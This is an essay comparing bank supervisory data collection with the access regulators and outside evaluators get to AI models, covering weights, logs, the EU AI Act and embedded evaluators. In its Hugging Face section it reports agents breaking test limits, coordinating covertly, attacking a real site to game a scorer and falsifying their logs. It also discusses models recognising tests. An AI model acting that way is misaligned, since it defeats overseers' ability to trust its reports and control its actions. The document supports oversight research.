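The euro area collects data on smaller business loans than the Fed does and shares the records among more institutions. Its register, AnaCredit, began in 2018 and covers bank lending to companies and other legal entities. A bank must report a borrower's loans once the borrower's total commitments with that bank reach €25,000, whereas the FR Y-14 corporate schedule starts at $1 million for a single loan. AnaCredit would therefore include two €15,000 loans from one bank to the same company, while the American schedule would omit two $900,000 loans. AnaCredit does not cover loans to individuals, so it has no equivalent of the Fed's monthly records on mortgages and credit cards.

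National central banks collect the data and pass them to the European Central Bank. Both can use the data for monetary policy, bank supervision, financial stability and research. A national central bank may also send some of the data back to lenders, so that a bank can see how much a borrower owes elsewhere. In the earlier example of the private credit fund, each of the four banks could learn about the other $1.5 billion without anyone publishing the fund's accounts. The public still cannot see the individual records, so outsiders in Europe also have difficulty checking work that supervisors base on them.

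## What access regulators and evaluators have to AI systems

Banks must send the Fed their loan records, but outsiders who examine an AI system mostly see what its developer agrees to show them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework from the auditing institute AVERI, they often see only the model's answers to their questions.

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a prompt into a response. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send prompts over the internet. Some customers use the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and visiting websites. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate systems that block dangerous prompts or responses.

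### Seven kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer documents | Test results, safety plans and descriptions of training | Does the developer's evidence support its claims? |
| Queries through the public interface | Responses from the product that customers use | What will the system do for an ordinary customer? |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Responses without classifiers, or from a version that does not refuse | What could the model do if someone got around the safeguards? |
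| Logs | Records of prompts, responses and agents' actions | What has the system already done? |
| Activations and gradients | Numbers from inside the model as it works | What inside the model leads to a response? |
| Fine-tuning | The right to train the model further | What could the model do after someone retrained it? |
| Full copy of the weights | The model itself, to run on any suitable computer | Are the results the same when the developer does not run the model? |

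These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most complete. An evaluator with a full copy of the weights can run and alter the model but can't see what its agents did for customers last week. The logs would show what the agents did, but not what they would have done with different instructions.

Documents help evaluators test an argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. It saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and loosely worded answers. The conclusion could still be true, but METR would have needed other evidence to find out.

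In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider queries the minimum for an audit because they provide direct evidence about a particular system. Queries can also uncover serious faults. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws that, combined with another technique, could have let an attacker impersonate a user on other websites.

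The evaluator still has to trust the developer to keep the model the same during the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers sometimes update a model partway through, or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. If a model answers 40% of the first 500 questions correctly, and an updated one answers 60% of the next 500, the overall score of 50% doesn't match the accuracy of either version.

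Evaluators can measure what a model is capable of, separately from what its developer prevents, by testing it without safeguards. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, but its classifiers stop 19 out of 20 of those, so an ordinary user would succeed 1.5% of the time. A much weaker model with no classifiers might also succeed 1.5% of the time, and an evaluator who could only test the models with their safeguards on would see the two as equally dangerous. But a flaw in the first model's classifiers could raise its success rate to 30%.

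When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got both the finished model and a "railfree" version. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR (2026) discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post.

Logs are better than tests for finding rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Logs of ten million sessions would contain about 100 cases, though the evaluator would have to find them. Customers' logs can contain private conversations and business secrets, so a developer has some good reasons to restrict access to them.

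Activations are the numbers that a model calculates on the way to a response, and gradients measure how a result would change if something else changed slightly. A toy model with two weights shows the difference:

a = w₁ × x

y = w₂ × a

If the input *x* is 3 and the weights *w₁* and *w₂* are 2 and 0.5, the activation *a* is 6 and the output *y* is 3. The gradient of *y* with respect to *w₁* is *w₂* × *x*, or 1.5, so raising *w₁* by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.15. Someone who could only query the model would see that an input of 3 produces an output of 3.

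An evaluator might find a pattern of activations that appears when a model recognises a test. If the model behaved well only when the pattern was present, its good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, cites earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Gradients help an evaluator search for failures, because they indicate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause one. With queries alone, the evaluator would have to try the changes one at a time.

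Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model does not normally show. Suppose a model answers 20% of difficult biology questions correctly, but 70% after an evaluator trains it on a few hundred similar ones. It may have been able to answer many of the questions before the training but withheld the answers. It may instead have learned them from the training, so the evaluator should test it on topics that the training did not cover.

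### How the argument about access developed

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is mainly about how developers should release AI systems to users. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. The paper proposes that developers instead let people use a system, usually through a cloud service, without being able to modify or copy it.

The same restrictions make it harder for an independent evaluator to examine the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query the system. White-box access to weights, activations and gradients lets an auditor search for failures more effectively, study how the model works and fine-tune it. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the developer's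 test results.

Cen and Alur agreed that some audits need more than query access but pointed out that stronger access carries greater risks. They did not settle when an auditor needs stronger access, and later work has tried to match access to the audit's purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and the highest would require much deeper access than most evaluators have.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) proposes three access levels for companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for AI models. According to the paper, these companies can already provide the second level. The third would include white-box access and probably more than 20 business days of testing. The paper reports that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, whose weights the developer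 keeps private. Most of the evidence that such access helps came from models whose weights anyone could download.

Access is also of little use to an evaluator who can't process what it provides. The title of a November 2026 paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, lists data and computing power as needs alongside access. A test with 50,000 prompts takes an evaluator about three weeks at 100 prompts an hour and five hours at 10,000 an hour.

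### Structured access and the security of weights

A developer could provide several of the seven kinds of access through structured access, which lets an evaluator send queries, read activations or fine-tune a model without receiving the weights. The evaluator might work through a special online interface, or at the developer's office on a computer that cannot send files outside.

The main reason not to hand over a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A developer can cancel a stolen password for an online model, but someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can neither see nor stop them.

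Model weights can be copied quickly. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing data from the computer storing the weights to ten gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 200 days, giving its security staff much longer to notice. The limit would barely affect an evaluator who needed only test scores and a few thousand transcripts.

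Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems that year. In one attempt, attackers stole a key for running publicly available models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but the consequences could have been much worse if METR had held a developer's model weights.

An evaluator's mistakes can also cause harm. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, meant to isolate one set of tests from the internet, but OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a configuration error had let its models go online. Keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers would not by itself have prevented this, because the models acted through Irregular's computers.

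Structured access can also protect the evaluator's secrets. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the model to answer them. A model that could answer 40% of the questions would score 70% if it had memorised half the answers. In one method, the evaluator and the developer use encryption or special hardware to run the test without showing each other their data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biology test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who say that with such a system Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

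This works well when the evaluator already knows which questions to ask. It is less suitable for investigations where each answer leads to a new question, such as finding out why an agent did something unexpected.

### What the law requires

Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply the documents it must keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

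Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information from an Article 91 request is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. These are the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which programs can query the model. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

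The article mentions source code but not weights, activations or fine-tuning. Source code includes the program that runs a model, but that program cannot produce useful answers without the weights. The words "further appropriate technical means" may well cover the weights. But a company could argue that the Commission does not need a copy of them if it can run its tests on the company's servers.

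The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first binding information requests that month. It can fine a provider that refuses access or gives misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The Act does not provide for regular collection of logs, so the Commission has to know which ones to request.

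Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation, on July 23, 2026. That September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for external auditors but is voluntary. OpenAI also has voluntary agreements to give CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to its systems.

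### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Many of the agents went outside the tests' limits and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and what access they had.

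OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they concealed it. The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

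The team found from these logs that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Without the agents' written reasoning, the team might have concluded from their actions that they wanted to steal the answers.

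On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because of that selection, the team could use them to study how agents attacked, but not to estimate what share of agents did. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, which it selected by searching for any use of the message board.

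The team then drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If agents outside the data had written 10% of the messages, the team would have failed to trace about ten of the 100.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had altered the evidence to make it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The team found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler cases. Logs can therefore be unreliable even if the developer hands over everything it has.

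METR had published its own list of what such an investigation needs shortly before this one began, as The Decoder reported. The access it got falls short of the list in several places:

| What METR said investigators need | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
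| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had shut down the internal model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody on the team could change an agent's instructions and see whether it would still attack. The team could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but couldn't find out how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

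The volume of data also limited the team, which had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that some had deliberately misled the team. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing time, which OpenAI provided free.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The report states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators stand by their substantive findings, but admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with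 a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about a company's goodwill.

### Testing a model before release

METR studied the agents after the attack, but an evaluator that tests a model before release needs a different kind of access. For example, a government institute might receive an unreleased model with its anti-hacking classifiers switched off and give it tasks on a simulated network.

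In this invented case, the model attacks targets outside its assignment in 20% of runs, compared with 5% for an older model. The whole network is simulated, so no real organisation is at risk.

The institute can measure the model's own tendency to exceed its instructions by turning the classifiers off. If they were on, it might see few completed attacks and be unable to tell whether the model had refrained or the classifiers had blocked it. The institute can also test two models in the same situation, which METR could not do with the internal model in the Hugging Face case.

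The 20% figure would come from a test where an attack is possible and the classifiers are off, so it would not be the rate of attacks in ordinary use. Customers would use the model with the classifiers on. To estimate the danger in practice, the institute would also need a test with the classifiers on and logs showing how often customers' agents end up in similar situations.

The result also would not explain why the newer model attacked more often. It might be more prone to exceed its instructions, or just better at completing the attacks it starts. Reading the model's reasoning or counting the attacks it began but did not finish could help distinguish these explanations.

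### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

METR, an outside evaluator, had already worked closely with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape their developers' control. The new pledges went further, because an evaluator with an employee's access could follow up a surprising result without negotiating for each new set of records.

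Anthropic carried out much of its pledge in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

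METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a narrower assignment and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on November 16. It said they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. What each evaluator may examine depends on a separate agreement:

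| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
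| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Goodfire's work with OpenAI may give an outside company white-box access to a closed model, which nobody had tried as of January. But the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

These terms give evaluators less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive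 conversation with them. This requirement could easily discourage an employee from reporting a problem.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve research team members and can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms Apollo published support much of the article's criticism.

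OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are fair points about a pilot, but Altman pledged access similar to an employee's.

The rules on publication are stricter for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo than for what Apollo finds in the records. The rules, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on the blog thezvi, bar Apollo from publishing information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can report the failure if it can find the gap in the monitoring records. Without access to those records, it needs OpenAI's confirmation.

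OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that the question remained open.

None of the four pilots covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, whereas METR's work at Anthropic includes the company's safety practices. An evaluator could find that OpenAI's tests for deception were excellent without learning whether the company had released a model that failed them. In a further assessment in early 2027, Transluce and OpenAI intend to examine how test results affect release decisions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers only the first six weeks.

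Both companies also choose their own evaluators, some of which do other business with them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it still depended on OpenAI for access.

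## Does the banking case support access to AI weights and logs?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company later repeated the comparison, arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect.

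Others have taken the comparison with banking further. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes public supervisors who could read a developer's internal documents, interview its staff and delay a release. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six features of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the financial crisis. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* draws lessons from bank stress tests.

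These writers mostly discuss examiners, capital buffers and stress tests. The FR Y-14 suggests a narrower argument for giving a regulator access to a company's records, with five premises:

1. The company's own risk assessment may be mistaken or self-serving.
2. Checking it requires information that only the company holds.
3. The company can put that information in a standard form.
4. The regulator has a method for turning the information into a risk estimate.
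5. The regulator can hold the information securely and at an acceptable cost.

All five hold fairly well for American mortgages. For AI, the first two usually hold, and the other three depend on what the regulator asks for.

### Mistaken or self-serving assessments

German banks estimated lower default risks where the estimates determined their capital requirements. The evidence that American banks do the same is weaker, but their estimates for the same borrower often differ, so some must be wrong.

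METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent test of an AI company's own assessment. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

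The public version gave nearly the same estimate as the private one but left out much of the doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that, according to the public version, AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was also just below two, but with the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic had more reason to overstate or understate the number, since faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators.

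Employees can also be wrong without any motive to mislead. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because the whole company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as one person does, and estimated the overall acceleration at a factor of about two (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

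### Information that only the company holds

Outsiders can't test a bank's mortgage book, but anyone can test a released AI model by sending it prompts. A regulator therefore needs the developer's help mainly with what the public can't access, such as unreleased models, agents that work inside the company, and incidents that no outsider noticed.

In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR estimated 1.9-fold, and said its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically compatible. But without the private data, METR could not have known how much the newest models would change the estimate.

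Some information is also private for a good reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing everything relevant to safety could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, much as it relies on the Fed's reading of confidential loan records.

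### A standard form

The Fed could build the FR Y-14 on accounts that banks already kept. Each loan had a balance, an interest rate and a due date. The Fed still had to settle many definitions, but it rarely had to decide what counted as a loan.

AI regulators would have to decide what an incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the definition of a reportable "critical" incident was still not settled.

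Even counting can be difficult. Suppose a developer gives its agents 1,000 tasks, each shared among 50 agents, and one task leads to a break-in. The developer would report a rate of one in 1,000 if it counted tasks, but could report one in 50,000 if it counted agents. A rule could set the unit, as the Fed set how to count missed credit card payments, but the regulator would first have to notice that developers could count differently.

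Mehta points out a deeper problem, which is that AI has no accounting identity to audit. The Fed can compare a bank's loan records with the total on its balance sheet and ask about a missing $500 million, but there is no equivalent total that would reveal that an AI developer had left out five incidents.

Mehta nevertheless outlines a standard report covering where the developer uses the model, evidence of what the model can do, and the state of the developer's security. The regulator would review the format at least once a year and could revise it faster when a new kind of risk appeared. This report could work for incidents with clear boundaries, such as an agent using a password it was not allowed to use. It would work less well for something like a gradual decline in a model's honesty.

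### A method for estimating risk

The Fed can estimate the expected loss on a mortgage from its record because it has records of many earlier mortgages that defaulted. Researchers have begun to build similar measures for AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its analysis of a single agent on probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD).

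The formula is easy to adapt. Take an invented agent that can make payments of up to $1 million. If it has a 0.01% chance per task of making an unauthorised payment, and its owner would typically lose 20% of the limit, the expected loss is:

0.01% × 20% × $1 million = $20 per task

The 0.01% is hard to estimate. If a tester runs 1,000 tasks and sees no unauthorised payment, the true chance of one could still be as high as 0.3% per task, at 95% confidence. The expected loss would then be $600 per task, 30 times the loss at 0.01%. Some of the harms that worry AI regulators, such as losing control of a model, also have no obvious dollar limit.

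Mehta proposes a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous or widely used systems. A model with C of 100, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 would score 40. If the developer persuaded the regulator that the model's autonomy was only 0.4, the score would fall to 20 without any change to the model.

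Banks have exploited this kind of freedom by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Mehta notes that under the Basel rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. The AI version would use standard tables for autonomy and reach, and developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one. This would make scores more comparable, but it would not show that a model with a score of 40 is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 20. Mehta acknowledges the criticism that such scores are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. He wants to test them in exercises before relying on them.

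The premise therefore fails for now if "risk estimate" means a forecast of losses like the Fed's. A regulator could still use standard records for more modest purposes, such as identifying safeguards that fail repeatedly. That is a good reason to collect the records, but not to make a large legal requirement depend on a single score.

### Security and cost

The workload for incident reports looks manageable. If a developer had 500 incidents a year and spent 20 hours on each report, it would need 10,000 hours, less than half the time an average bank spends on the FR Y-14. Searching logs for incidents could take much more work than writing them up. The burden would be heaviest for small developers, and Mehta warns that heavy rules could protect large companies from competition. A minimum size for reporting, like the Fed's threshold of $100 billion in assets, would mostly avoid this.

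Security is a harder problem. Wills notes that hackers could target supervisors for their knowledge of the companies. Stolen incident reports could reveal weaknesses that a developer had not yet fixed, though they would do less damage than stolen weights. Mehta's reporting format leaves out weights, user data and commercially sensitive details.

Mehta also warns that the government might misuse the data, a danger that comparisons with banking tend to overlook. It could use safety reports to monitor developers' capabilities for other purposes, or to punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. Limits on how officials may use the data would help, as would having the reporting law expire unless the legislature renews it.

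### Matching the parts

The comparison is closer for some parts of the stress test than for others.

| Bank stress test | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Loan record | Log entry | A log can contain almost anything, and an agent may be able to alter it |
| Historical defaults | Incident records | Incidents are few and have no agreed definition |
| Recession scenario | Evaluation task | The model may recognise the test |
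| Supervisory model | Independent test suite | The tests produce success rates, not losses |
| None | Weights | Weights are the system itself, not a record about it |

Some AI agents have tampered with their own records, which a borrower can't do to a bank's ledger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs during the Hugging Face incident, and recommends that the system watching an agent write the log, never the agent itself. Who wrote a log may therefore matter more to a regulator than how detailed it is.

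AI regulators have one advantage over the Fed because they can run experiments. The Fed has to infer from old records which borrowers would default in a recession. An evaluator can give an AI model the same task 10,000 times, then change one instruction and run it again. Direct testing can therefore make up for some of the loss history that AI lacks.

This also affects how independent the regulator can be. To estimate trading losses, the Fed chooses the market shock but relies on sensitivities that the bank calculates. An AI regulator that accepts a developer's own test scores would be in a similar position. If it ran its own tests on the developer's servers, it would depend less on the developer than the Fed depends on banks for trading losses, provided it could confirm which model it was testing.

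The banking case offers almost no support for giving a regulator a copy of the weights. A thief could run a model from stolen weights, whereas stealing mortgage records doesn't let anyone collect the repayments. Weights also wouldn't fit into a reporting schedule. The fields in a loan record are defined, so an analyst knows what a credit score of 645 means, but a single weight has no such meaning. To learn much from the weights, the regulator would usually have to run the model or examine its activations, which it could do on the developer's premises.

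Aviation may be a better comparison than banking. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). An inspector has to examine the aircraft as well as the paperwork, but doesn't need to own a copy of the aircraft.

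### Too few incidents, and models that change

Critics can reasonably say that the FR Y-14 is useful because banks have made millions of loans, and AI has nothing comparable. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, but with so few cases, the 95% range runs from roughly one in 130,000 to one in 14,000.

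That range would narrow over time if models stayed the same. Mehta argues that banking also needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how risks at different banks were connected, so a lack of data is a reason to start collecting it. This is only partly convincing, because a model from 2024 may behave very differently from one released two years later, while mortgages from 2013 can be a good guide to those from 2023. Old incident records will be less useful for predicting how often the next model will misbehave, but they will probably remain useful for learning how passwords leak or network filters fail, since developers may keep the same security systems when they replace a model.

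### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's 2025 safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the tests run by an automated system (G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*). Anthropic also said that earlier models might have recognised tests as artificial and played along.

The effect on test results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it takes for real situations and in none that it recognises. If it recognises 13% of the tests, the measured rate is 8.7%, which is close to 10%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2%. The 13% figure counts only cases where the model showed its awareness, so the true share could be higher.

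The evidence from 2026 concerns concealment. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators of the Hugging Face attack received, an agent had altered the evidence of what it did. This figure doesn't measure test awareness, and it is weak evidence about agents in general because the transcripts were not a random sample. But it shows that a regulator can't assume that a model's behaviour, or its account of that behaviour, is unaffected by the evaluation.

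Banks also prepare for tests. The Fed makes this harder by waiting until a date in the fourth quarter has passed before choosing it as the one for which banks must report their trading positions. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* recommends keeping the details of AI evaluations secret. It compares developers that know their tests in advance to the banks that worked with rating agencies to design mortgage securities that would get high ratings. It also cites the secrecy of the Fed's models as good practice, although the Fed has since published them.

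An AI regulator could publish how it scores a test and keep the tasks secret. This would stop a developer from training a model on the answers, but the model could still detect that a situation was artificial. Logs from ordinary use are the best check on that, because they show what the model did outside tests. The objection therefore supports giving the regulator access to logs rather than relying on evaluations alone.

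### Private data and different kinds of logs

A developer's logs may include medical questions, a company's source code and other private material. Logs also differ between developers, since one may record every command an agent runs while another records only its final answer. The Fed also collects sensitive data about households, but in defined fields. A complete AI conversation could reveal far more about a person than a credit score.

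Regulators can avoid most of this by asking for a short report on each incident instead of the raw logs. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes customer data. But the developer would then decide what counts as an incident, so someone independent still has to look at the underlying logs.

An examiner who checks 100 random loan files has a good chance of finding a fault that affects 3% of all files. If one AI log in 35,000 contains an incident, a random sample of 100 logs has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The examiner would need to search all the logs with software, which could run on the developer's servers and show only the suspicious passages. The developer could remove users' names before the examiner reads those passages. The power to search logs is much stronger than the power to receive reports, but it doesn't require the regulator to store millions of conversations.

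Commercial secrets are harder to remove because they may be part of the evidence. A person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to CNA. A public regulator could see that information under a duty of confidentiality, as the Fed does with bank data, without negotiating each time over what to publish.

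### Who would read the reports?

Governments would struggle to match what AI companies pay experts, and Wills warns that underpaid supervisors may become too deferential to the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a related problem with a proposal to have CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluate models before release. The proposal would not let CAISI block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be nearly meaningless if the agency were understaffed.

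The number of reviewers matters as well as their skill. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six METR employees cannot audit Anthropic, and that Anthropic's comparison to banks works against the company because large banks get teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is right that six people can't read everything, but bank examiners don't either. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Fed mainly checks whether a bank has strong processes for managing risk, and only occasionally examines particular data in depth.

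Standard reports would save some of this scarce time, because software can sort them and flag unusual cases for staff to examine. But the reports can't replace the staff. When the Fed and other agencies ran their first stress test in 2009, they needed more than 150 people to question the banks' figures, even though bank supervision was already well established.

Access also achieves little if the supervisor can't act on what it finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because the bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, the supervisor can escalate from questions to orders, and it can ultimately restrict the bank's business. They find that Anthropic's plan lacks all three. Even a supervisor with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its most severe measures before the bank collapsed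 in 2023.

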